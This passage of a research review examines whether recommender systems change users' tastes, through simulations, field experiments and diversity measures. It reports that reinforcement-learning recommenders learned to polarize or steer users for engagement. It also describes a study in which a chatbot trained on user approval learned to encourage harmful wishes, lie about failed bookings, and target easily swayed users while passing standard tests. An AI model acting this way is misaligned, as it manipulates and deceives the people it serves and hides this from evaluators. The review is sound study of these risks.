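Knight's model fits poorly with Russell's account in two ways. In Knight's model, an accurate system bores people, which makes them harder to satisfy with the items it keeps supplying. Knight also wants platforms to judge recommendations over longer periods, but in Russell's account a longer horizon is what gives a system an incentive to change its users. If tastes take years to develop, a long-horizon system might serve listeners better and still have a reason to steer them.

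The five models differ on whether tastes move at all:

| Model | Do tastes move? | What the loop produces |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | No | Choices more alike than under ideal recommendations |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, with each click or missed click | Extreme interest in a few items |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | Yes, beyond the system's prediction | Stronger likes and dislikes |
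| Dean and Morgenstern | Yes, towards liked items and away from disliked ones | Tastes that converge on the item shown |
| Knight | Yes, up and then down with familiarity | Overexposure and boredom |

Only the four models in which tastes change are relevant to preference change, and that change is an assumption in all four. Their results describe where the assumed change would lead.

### What would break the loop

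A simple version of Jiang and colleagues' model shows how much depends on the assumed response. Suppose that each showing of an item changes the user's interest according to

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b$$

Let $b=0.05$ and let her interest start at 1. If $k=0.1$, it rises to 1.15, 1.32 and 1.50 in the first three rounds and keeps growing. If $k=-0.1$, it falls to 0.95, 0.91 and 0.86 and settles at 0.5. Boredom could make $k$ negative, as could friends, school or other media that pull her back towards her usual interests. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, but they leave boredom out of their model.

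Jiang and colleagues' simulation includes something like boredom. They drew $\delta$ from a range centred on zero, so about half the items had a negative value. A click on one of these items lowers interest and a missed click raises it, which keeps interest close to zero. They state that interest goes to an extreme for every item, but this follows from their update rule only for items with a positive $\delta$.

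Exploration, or sometimes showing items the system does not expect to do best, works well when tastes are fixed. For the viewer with ten topics, the system could give one slot in twenty to a topic chosen at random. Each topic would then get a random showing about once every 200 slots, and the estimates for the five lost topics would gradually rise to their true value of 50%.

Exploration can speed up changes in taste. When Jiang and colleagues added small amounts of random noise to the oracle's estimates, the user's interests changed faster, because the noise uncovered items that clicks reinforced more quickly. Only larger amounts slowed the change, and even completely random recommendations changed interests slowly.

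Their best remedy combined continuous exploration with a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one item. This would do little for a user who is interested in chess rather than in a particular video, since a hundred new chess videos would reinforce the same interest. The objection by Kalimeris and colleagues is strongest in this case. They suggest making the system update its model of the user more slowly, which kept recommendations more varied in their simulations.

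Dean and Morgenstern use randomness more selectively, to keep preferences from shifting. Suppose a user's preferences lie midway between two items, at an angle of 30 degrees from each. Always showing her one of the items eventually aligns her preferences with it, but choosing between the two at random with equal probability keeps her preferences close to the middle. Their proof assumes that people become less sensitive to recommendations over time. The method also needs a catalogue with a suitable mix of items, and the system has to work out the user's original preferences while its recommendations are changing them.

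Users can also break the loop by ignoring what the system offers. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West simulated users who value some items more than others. A simulated user who always follows the recommendations may end up with extreme content. But if users get little value from that content and skip it, the system can learn to recommend it less.

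### Evidence for the assumed dynamics

None of these papers uses observed changes in people's tastes to estimate how tastes move. Kalimeris and colleagues took their starting values from real ratings of films on MovieLens and songs on Yahoo, but simulated all the drift that followed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that testing their theory would require a good proxy for users' interest.

Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and co-authors, which found that both the recommended films and the films that users engaged with became less varied over time. This finding fits a model in which interest grows with exposure and the example with ten topics and fixed tastes equally well. Another difficulty with such data, Chaney and colleagues point out, is that MovieLens runs its own recommender, so the ratings already reflect its suggestions.

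Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Facebook video recommender. They selected users whose videos over a week were more than 25% borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For about 37,000 of these users, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, and they left the feeds of a similar group unchanged. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively fewer of these videos than the other group, and their overall interaction with content rose by up to 2%.

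The experiment tests the remedy but not whether the users' tastes had changed, because nobody measured what they would have chosen from the same set of videos before and after. If repeated exposure had given them a strong taste for borderline videos, we would expect them to engage less when Facebook removed most of those videos. The increase in engagement is easier to explain if the system had misjudged their tastes or if they had seen too many of these videos.

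## What happens in simulations that reward long-term engagement?

Carroll and colleagues tested whether a long-horizon recommender changes preferences by simulating users whose preferences they could read directly. They trained two recommenders on these users with the same software and changed only the discount factor, which was 0 for the myopic system and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. If the long-horizon system changes users' preferences more, the likely reason is that it is rewarded for later engagement.

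### Users who adopt convenient tastes

In this simulation a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is every item. The value of an item to her is the cosine of the angle between the two directions: 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles, −1 for the opposite. Carroll and colleagues use this value as their measure of engagement. A slate is a mixture of items (mostly items near 60°, for example), and the user must pick one. Her probability of picking item $x$ is

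$$P(x)\propto P(x\text{ in slate})\,e^{\beta x^\top u}$$

where $x^\top u$ is the cosine and $\beta$ sets how strongly her taste governs her choice. If a perfect match and its opposite are equally common in the slate, she is about 7 times as likely to pick the match when $\beta=1$, and about 3,000 times as likely when $\beta=4$.

The researchers made $\beta$ depend on the preference itself. It peaks at 1 for users at 80° and at 4 for users at 270°. When offered an even mixture of all items, a user at 80° gets an average value of 0.45 per choice, and a user at 270° gets 0.86. This design makes users at 270° easier to satisfy because their choices are less random, which is the reason Russell gives. All users start near 130°, about 50° from the weaker attractor and 140° from the stronger one.

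For the way preferences move, Carroll and colleagues adapted a theory by the economist Douglas Bernheim and co-authors, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. A user who might change her preference from $u$ to $u'$ gives the new one the value

$$V(u')=\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,x^\top u+(1-\lambda)\,x^\top u'\right]$$

where $x$ is an item she expects to consume. The first term judges it by her present taste and the second by the taste she would adopt. The higher the value, the more likely she is to adopt the preference. If she expects a feed full of chess, she will enjoy it more if she likes chess, though in the experiments her present taste has nine times the weight of the new one ($\lambda=0.9$).

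Carroll and colleagues assume that users overestimate how much the next slate will resemble the most common items in the current one. They model this by cubing each item's share and rescaling the results to sum to 100%. After a slate that is 60% chess and 40% cooking, the user expects the next one to be 77% chess. The recommender thus changes tastes by changing what people expect to be offered, whereas in the models of Jiang and colleagues and of Dean and Morgenstern, the recommended item changes tastes directly.

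### Recovering preferences from logs

Carroll and colleagues wanted a method that would work from a company's records of slates and choices, so they simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each. They trained a neural network on 7,500 and kept the other 2,500 to check it.

The network takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice rule converts this into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real picks, without using any data on the preferences themselves.

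The researchers forecast the effect of a recommender that nobody has deployed by simulating its users. The recommender produces a slate for a simulated user, and the researchers draw her choice from the network's prediction, add both the slate and the choice to her history, and repeat. Averaging many runs gives a forecast for the whole population. A second version of the network estimates a user's initial preferences from later choices, then forecasts how those preferences would have developed under another recommender. Companies would need this version because their existing users' preferences may already have shifted.

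The method depends on knowing the choice rule, because a choice reflects more than taste. Carroll and colleagues found that the network's estimates stayed close to the best possible ones when they gave it somewhat wrong values of $\beta$, but got worse with larger errors. They also acknowledge that different preferences can in principle produce identical choices.

The simulated logs were also unusually helpful. In half the histories, the recommender picked slates at random from a varied set, and in the other half it mostly showed an even mixture of everything. A real platform's logs, by contrast, mostly contain what its own ranking selected.

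### What the long-horizon system did

People's tastes change without any recommender, so a shift alone is not suspicious. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the shifts under a recommender with "natural preference shifts". Ideally these would be the changes in a person who knew about all the available content and could choose freely among it. Nobody can observe such a person, so the researchers use the changes that occur under random recommendations. In the simulation, most users' preferences naturally shifted towards 80°, the nearer attractor. The long-horizon system drove them to 270° instead, and the myopic system pushed them in the same direction but much less.

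To put a number on the difference, the researchers take the items that users chose under a recommender and ask how much those items would have been worth to the same users with other preferences:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's preference under the recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preference used for comparison, either her initial one or the one she would have developed naturally. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, measured by each preference and averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

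| System | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. The items its users chose had zero value on average when judged by their initial tastes, and negative value when judged by the tastes they would have developed naturally. But the myopic system also shifted users' tastes. The gap between the first two columns is 7.57 for the long-horizon system and 3.72 for the myopic one, so by this measure nearly half of the shift would have occurred without any reward for later engagement.

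### The penalty and its price

The penalized systems in the table lose reward for moving users away from both standards. Subtracting the two distances from engagement, with weights that make all three terms count equally, gives the objective

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t+x_t^\top u_0+x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

where $u_0$ is the initial preference and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ is the preference under random recommendations.

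Suppose a user started at 130°, is now at 270°, and would have been at 80° under random recommendations. An item at 270° suits her perfectly now, but it scores 1.00 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75. An item at 120° scores −0.87 + 0.98 + 0.77 = 0.88, so the system scores higher by offering her things she has come to dislike. If she would have reached 270° anyway, the item at 270° scores 1.00 − 0.77 + 1.00 = 1.23, and she gets what she now wants. The natural term protects changes that the recommender did not cause, if the estimate of those changes is right. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method will also penalize some harmless systems, because no list of safe shifts is complete.

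In the table, the penalty lowers the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalized system gets less engagement than an ordinary myopic one, so in this simulation a company that adopted it would lose more engagement from the penalty than it gained from long-horizon training.

These figures come from systems trained and tested on the true simulated users, which no company has. The penalty still worked when the researchers trained on the network's imitation of the users and tested on the true ones. The long-horizon system then scored 5.61 by initial preferences with the penalty and −1.24 without it. The network was less reliable for auditing. For the unpenalized long-horizon system in the table, it estimated scores of 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true scores were −0.08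 and −1.09. It still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one, but it made the system that most needed flagging look much safer than it was.

### Polarizing users with opposing content

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated something closer to Russell's political example. "User tampering" is their term for manipulating a person's opinions through recommendations to raise long-term engagement. They say a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations sometimes differ from those it would have learned to make, with the same training, in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. This definition makes precise reallyeli's question on the Effective Altruism Forum about what best explains a trained system's behaviour.

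Their recommender shows each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a post from each of the other two sources. When a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on posts from her own side rises, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized. They describe their version as greatly simplified.

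The recommender has no model of anyone's opinions. It sees six numbers, which are the recommendations and clicks so far from each source, and it learns by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999. For left-wing users it arrived at a strategy in three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist posts and found out what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on.
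3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often.

The system did the reverse for right-wing users. It gave centrists, whom the posts could not polarize, recommendations that matched their initial tastes, so the second phase is hard to explain as a mere failure to identify the user. The system also used the strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

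The system gave up clicks in the second phase and recovered them later, the pattern that would support Russell's claim about cause. How much it could gain depends on the strength of the polarization rule. If each right-wing post multiplied the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1, showing her only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average from 30 posts. Showing her seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. Steering her would lose clicks if each right-wing post raised her chance by less than about 2.6%.

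Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned strategy with a crude one that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The crude strategy earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative strategy even though a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the comparison also means that manipulation added little reward here. The crude strategy also involves some manipulation, since about three of its ten random recommendations come from the opposing side.

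They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy. Deep Q-learning, which they regard as standard in industry, has no such guarantee, and they suggest that others repeat the experiment with it.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Language models can be trained on their users' reactions, much as recommenders are. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, talk to simulated users. Language models played these users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with the retrained chatbot. They used about 130,000 opening situations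 of four kinds.

| Situation | Chatbot replies | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky act | 2 | Trying the act and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
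| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and the researchers also found it in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In the therapy setting, they then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users and behaved appropriately with the other 98%. Carroll explains in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, that the gameable users were described as dependent on the therapist's advice, and that the chatbot learned during training to pick up on this.

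A summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs* on the forum LessWrong suggests that the number of gameable users in the training data probably matters more than their share. On a platform with a billion users, a 2% minority would be 20 million people. A study that averaged over all users would also measure only a fiftieth of the effect on that minority. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original chatbot on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

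Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, but this had little benefit. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of wanting them, perhaps by remarking that subtitles are tiring. A recommender trained with Carroll and colleagues' penalty on one measure of preference shift could likewise learn to influence users in ways that measure doesn't capture.

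These experiments show a system exploiting people because it is rewarded for doing so, but they don't show it changing what people want. Williams and colleagues therefore called the behavior "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they thought suited deeper and more lasting effects, such as changed preferences. In the therapy setting, for example, a user already wants to gamble, and the chatbot learns that she will reward it for agreeing. The advice setting comes closest to Russell's mechanism, because the first reply can lead a hesitant user to try something harmful, and her experience then raises her later ratings. The researchers admit that the harmful act goes well more reliably than is realistic.

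They also tried training over as many as ten turns, but it was too unstable for the longer horizon to make much difference. All the behaviour in the table appeared with horizons of one or two turns, so a model can exploit weaknesses users already have without long-term planning.

### Simulators fitted to real logs

Newer simulators base more of their users' behaviour on real records. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) tests a long-horizon recommender in KuaiSim, a simulator built on logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. KuaiSim's users can like, comment, follow, dislike an item or leave, whereas the simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' work must always choose something. The experiments test whether the method improves long-term performance and reliably narrows down the possible recommendations, but not what happens to users' preferences.

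The Kuaishou data could help with that question because the platform inserted randomly selected videos into ordinary feeds, and reactions to those videos don't depend on what its ranking would have chosen. But a feed with a few random videos is still mostly personalized, so the data could give only a rough idea of natural preference shifts.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a model to predict how people will respond, then lets recommenders interact with it for ten turns. Altering a user's recorded history sharply lowered the model's predicted interest in related items. A model that assumed fixed tastes would also lower its prediction if the new history suggested that the user had never liked those items, so the drop need not reflect a change in taste. The paper calls the model a useful stand-in for a reward and "not an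 oracle" for human behaviour.

Fitting a simulator to logs thus makes its clicks more realistic but doesn't show whether its simulated users' preferences change the way real people's do. A stronger test would be to use the fitted model to forecast what people will choose from a fixed set of items after months with a new recommender, then offer them those items and compare their choices with the forecast.

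### From simulated users to real ones

Carroll and colleagues write that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that "not all real settings will necessarily have that property". Two parts of Russell's claim are assumptions in their simulation. The borrowed theory builds in preference change, and the different values of $\beta$ determine which changes increase engagement. If $\beta$ were the same all around the circle, no preference would yield more engagement than any other, and the system would gain almost nothing by changing anyone's preferences. The experiment does test the causal claim, and it shows that ordinary training can find and follow a strategy of changing users when doing so increases engagement. This counters the objection that the task is too hard in principle. The experiment does not estimate how often real platforms present the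 opportunity, and Carroll and colleagues say that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Some of the simulations' simplifications favour steering. Users cannot leave while the system is moving them through tastes it serves badly, and the recommender chooses from only six kinds of slate, so it has far fewer strategies to try than it would on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans use three sources and one rule of influence, with no outside events. The simulations' length could work the other way, because ten or thirty steps is short compared with years on a platform, and a longer horizon gives slow changes more time to increase engagement.

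The simulation results also apply only to platforms that train their recommenders for long-term engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the typical task as predicting clicks or some other measure of value from past records, which is the myopic case. *RecoMind* (2025) calls the switch to reinforcement learning costly and risky for existing industrial systems, and proposes a cheaper way to make it.

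Where companies have switched to rewarding long-term engagement, the published gains do not show whether users changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender trained this way. One improvement to the method raised watch time by 0.85%, and an earlier one had nearly tripled the number of candidate videos from outside the usual top ranks. The survey notes that the experiment did not isolate how recommendations change users over time. The extra viewing may have come from a better selection of videos.

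Spotify's designers have been more explicit about changing behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender they built for listening over months. It is based on the hypothesis that recommendations add to long-term satisfaction by forming "item-level listening habits", meaning recurring engagement with particular pieces of content. One of the system's models forecasts how strong a user's future habit with an item will be. If the hypothesis is right, the system is rewarded for creating habits, though a user can form a new habit without a change in taste.

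## How can a change in taste be told apart from a change in what is shown?

A Spotify user who now plays the same song every morning may have come to like it more, or she may play it because the app puts it at the top of her screen. The company's records look the same either way. They contain only her choices among the options the recommender showed her, and it picked those options partly based on her earlier choices. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, by Krauth, Wang and Jordan, addresses this feedback loop.

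Suppose a viewer clicks on 60% of the chess videos she sees and 30% of the cooking videos, and neither rate ever changes. At first the platform shows her equal numbers of each, so she clicks on 45% of her feed, and two thirds of her clicks go to chess. After the system learns that she prefers chess, it shows her nine chess videos for every cooking video. She now clicks on 57% of her feed, and 95% of her clicks go to chess. Only the feed has changed, but the records make it look as if her tastes have narrowed and she has become easier to satisfy.

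Her click rate within chess can also rise without a change in her taste. If she clicks on 80% of the fast games she is shown and 40% of the lectures, moving from an even mix to three fast games per lecture raises her click rate from 60% to 70%. Finer categories don't solve the problem, because the system also learns which fast games she prefers. An analyst needs to compare her choices from the same menu at two dates, but a personalized feed seldom shows the same menu twice.

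### Designs that hold the menu still

Randomly assigning users to different recommenders ensures that the groups start with much the same mix of tastes. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* notes that such experiments are usually considered the gold standard for establishing causes, and researchers have run them on Netflix, Spotify and X. But the groups also see different items, so if they choose differently during the experiment, the recommender has changed what they consume but not necessarily their tastes.

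Let $Y(F,T)$ be the average click rate of users with feed $F$ and taste $T$. The subscript 0 stands for the feed or taste that people have after six months with the old recommender, and 1 for the one they have after six months with a new recommender. The total effect of the new recommender has two parts:

$$Y(F_1,T_1)-Y(F_0,T_0)=\big[Y(F_1,T_1)-Y(F_0,T_1)\big]+\big[Y(F_0,T_1)-Y(F_0,T_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the feed and the second is the effect of taste. Suppose the click rate is 11% in the new group and 8% in the old one. Dividing this difference of 3 percentage points between feed and taste requires $Y(F_0,T_1)$, the click rate of people who have spent six months with the new recommender and then see the old group's feed. The experiment doesn't measure that rate. If it is 8.5%, taste accounts for 0.5 points and the feed for 2.5.

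If an experiment gives two groups different algorithms, one way to tell a change in taste from a change in what is shown is to offer both groups the same items at the end, preferably a random selection. zdgroff proposed something close to this on the Effective Altruism Forum. Another way is to return everyone to the same algorithm and see whether the difference between the groups lasts. A lasting difference is evidence about taste only if the algorithm ignores what users did during the experiment. Otherwise, it will keep showing the groups different items because their histories differ.

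Platforms can separate a change in taste from a change in what is shown by freezing personalization for a random group of users. Suppose a film service starts to label award-winning films. People click on the labelled films, the system recommends more of them, and viewing rises further even if nobody's taste has changed. Users in the frozen group see the labels too, but the system picks their films using only what they watched before the experiment. Since an old history goes out of date, the service could instead give each of these users the recommendations of a similar person who has not seen the labels. A third version personalizes for clusters of similar users, so that each person's clicks have little influence on their own recommendations.

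If the personalized feed is itself the suspected cause, as in Russell's argument, freezing it from the start would remove what might change people's tastes. The platform would have to let personalization run for months and freeze the feed only for a short measurement at the end.

Researchers can also survey both groups outside the platform, where the recommender doesn't control the options. Some people drop out of surveys, though, and others report tastes they don't act on. None of these designs alone can separate a change in taste from a change in what people know about the options. Giving everyone previews and descriptions before they choose would reduce the difference in knowledge between the groups, though probably not remove it.

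### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign against late-night use on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. This made the clips more likely to appear, and the boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the boost directly changed at most one of about 3,200 videos over the eight days.

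Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 users outside it, all active on the first day. In the boosted group, 18.5% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the comparison group. The boosted group then spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the four fifths of the boosted group who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that receiving one raised late-night use by 93%, but this is a percentage of the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night during the experiment. The boost could reach only people who did, so the increase relative to their own usual late-night use was smaller.

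The effects outlasted the campaign. The weekly estimates, which differ slightly from the daily ones above, were:

| Boosted group compared with the rest | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear difference |

The increase in late-night use is statistically clear in every week. The evidence for a lasting increase in total use is weaker, because the estimate is not significant at the 5% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign.

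Luo and colleagues think that the algorithm learned something and the users did not. On their account, the system had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos and had too little data to correct itself. They also assume that the platform doesn't revise its recommendations after every small signal. If the system's estimate of a taste is $m_0$ and the true taste is $\theta$, new data moves the estimate, on average, to

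$$m=(1-\omega)\,m_0+\omega\,\theta$$

where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the data are more informative. The recommendations change only if $m$ differs from $m_0$ by more than some threshold. Suppose the ideal share of celebrity videos for a user is 0.30, the system's estimate is 0.10, and the threshold is 0.05. Ordinary data with $\omega=0.1$ moves the estimate to 0.12, and nothing happens. Data from the campaign with $\omega=0.5$ moves it to 0.20, and the feed changes for good. The user's taste $\theta$ is constant throughout, but this is an assumption of the model and not something the experiment found.

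The feeds changed and stayed changed after the boost ended. Over the next eight weeks, the boosted group's recommendations had a 3.9% larger share of games, a 2.5% larger share of anime and a 2.4% smaller share of videos about books than the comparison group's. These differences are relative and the shares are small, so games went only from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. The categories that gained most were generally those that had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds before the experiment.

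A change in users could also have produced this pattern. The clips might have worked as advertisements for celebrities, so that people clicked on more entertainment and the system followed them. To test this, Luo and colleagues split the number of videos played into two factors:

$$\text{played}=\text{recommended}\times\text{conversion rate}$$

The conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that people watch. If the clips had worked as advertisements, this rate should have risen most in categories close to celebrity entertainment. It rose in almost every category, usually by less than 1% in the weeks after the campaign, and the size of the rise was not clearly related to closeness ($p=0.23$). Changes in categories' shares of recommendations were strongly related to closeness ($p<0.001$). Luo and colleagues also found no effect on how much people watched live streams, which the boost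 did not apply to. That viewing should have risen too if the celebrities had made people fonder of the platform as a whole.

### How far the experiment excludes a change in users

The conversion test makes a new liking for celebrities less likely, but it doesn't explain the general rise in conversion rates. Luo and colleagues attribute that rise to better choices within each category, like the fast games in the chess example. A general increase in people's liking for short videos would produce the same rise, and researchers could not detect it from live streams. Luo and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform.

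A habit of staying up late is harder to dismiss. By week 8, late-night use was still higher, but total use was not clearly different. A new habit of watching in bed would raise use at night, whereas a better-matched feed should hold people's attention at any hour. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would lead people to repeat their existing viewing, not reshape their feeds across 38 categories. But the platform's recommender takes the time of day into account. If it shows more games and anime at night, people who stay up later will see more of both, even if its estimate of their tastes has not changed. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would test this.

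Luo and colleagues also expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates are consistent with this, as the share of celebrity videos rose by 1.7% for the middle fifth of users and hardly at all for the fifth who had seen the most, but the differences between these groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

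The platform could have helped to settle the matter by basing some boosted users' recommendations after the campaign only on what they had watched before 29 April. If their late-night use had stayed high, the users themselves had changed, whereas a fall to the comparison group's level would have meant that the feed was responsible. The experiment had no such group and no survey of what people liked before and after the campaign.

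It is still strong evidence for the claim about exposure, because a tiny random change in the ranking altered what people watched for weeks. Luo and colleagues think the platform gained engagement by discovering a taste that people already had. If they are right, the gain did not require users to become easier to satisfy or the system to be rewarded for changing them.

### Users who behave with the algorithm in mind

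All of these designs treat a click or a "like" as a response to the item on the screen, but it may also be an attempt to influence what is recommended next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who skips a "guilty pleasure" song she enjoys because she doesn't want Spotify to recommend more like it. They call such a user strategic, unlike a naive user, who responds only to how much she enjoys the current item.

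The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom they analysed 657. Each person listened to songs for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player picked the songs at random for everyone, so nothing a participant did could affect the next song. Cen and colleagues varied only what they told people:

- They told half the participants that they would get personalized recommendations at the end. They told the others that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population.
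- Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. A third group got no such information.

Participants in the likes group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those in the listening-time group. The promise of recommendations also changed almost every behaviour the researchers measured. The songs came from the same random pool, and a few sentences of instructions are unlikely to change anyone's taste in music, so the differences in recorded behaviour probably don't reflect differences in taste.

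Participants might have taken the message about likes as a request to press the buttons. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, partly because the promise of recommendations also had an effect. But if people pressed the buttons to get better recommendations, the message about likes should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations, and the researchers found no significant interaction between the two. They suggest that some people plan ahead out of habit, even when they have nothing to gain. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants described similar behavior on real platforms. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some hid their preferences so that the algorithm would not pigeonhole them.

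Users can also influence each other's feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) use game theory in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* to analyse users who act together to amplify content. A like given for that purpose is weak evidence of how much the person enjoyed the post.

When users choose what to click in order to influence later recommendations, they can appear to gain or lose interest in a topic even if their tastes have not changed. A viewer who learns that clicking on one chess video leads to twenty more being recommended may stop clicking on them while still liking chess as much as ever. Showing everyone the same options does not solve this problem if they believe the platform is still tracking their choices. A careful test would tell participants that their choices will not affect later recommendations, and would give them a reason to choose what they want, such as getting to watch the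 video they pick.

### Individual and aggregate diversity

Many studies of recommenders measure how varied consumption is, and the answer depends on whose consumption they measure. *Individual diversity* is how varied one person's consumption is, and *aggregate diversity* is how evenly the consumption of the whole population is spread over items or genres. A common measure for both is the concentration index, the sum of the squared shares:

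$$C=\sum_g s_g^2$$

where $s_g$ is the share of plays that go to genre $g$. It is the probability that two plays picked at random belong to the same genre, so a higher value means less diversity.

Imagine four listeners who each play 70% pop and 10% of each of three other genres. The concentration index, which is the sum of the squared genre shares, is $0.7^2+3\times0.1^2=0.52$ for each listener and for the group. Later, each listener plays only one genre, and no two play the same one. Every listener's index rises to 1, which means no diversity. But each genre now has a quarter of all plays, so the group's index falls to $4\times0.25^2=0.25$, which is the most diversity four genres allow.

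Homogenization, meaning that different people's consumption becomes more alike, needs a separate figure. One option is the probability that two plays from two *different* listeners belong to the same genre, called the overlap in this table:

| What the four listeners play | Individual index | Aggregate index | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% pop, 10% of each other genre | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| One genre each, all different | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
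| All four genres equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the listeners moved from the second row to the third, each would have more varied habits and they would all be more alike, while the aggregate index stayed the same. For $N$ listeners with equal numbers of plays, the three figures obey

$$C_{\text{aggregate}}=\frac{1}{N}\,C_{\text{individual}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\text{overlap}$$

where $C_{\text{individual}}$ is the average over listeners. With four listeners, individual habits make up a quarter of the aggregate figure. With a million, they make up a millionth, so national charts or a platform's total plays contain almost no information about whether individual listeners are narrowing.

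All three figures are usually calculated from plays, which depend on the menu. The viewer who clicked on 60% of chess videos and 30% of cooking videos had a concentration index of 0.56 at the start and 0.90 at the end, although their tastes had not changed. To detect a change in preferences, researchers would have to calculate the index from choices people made from the same menu.

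## Do recommendations change how much people like things?

Some experiments avoid the problem of a changing set of options by having everyone rate the same film or watch the same episode. The researchers vary only what the recommender predicts about it.

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether displayed predictions influence how people rate films on the site MovieLens. They asked members to rate films they had already rated. When the site showed no prediction, people mostly repeated their earlier rating. When it showed a false prediction, one star above or below that rating, they tended to move towards it. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* adds that some switched from a negative rating to a positive one, or the reverse. In another experiment, members rated films they had not rated before, and again leaned towards the displayed prediction, whether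 or not the researchers had skewed it. Members were also less satisfied with the system when its predictions were inaccurate.

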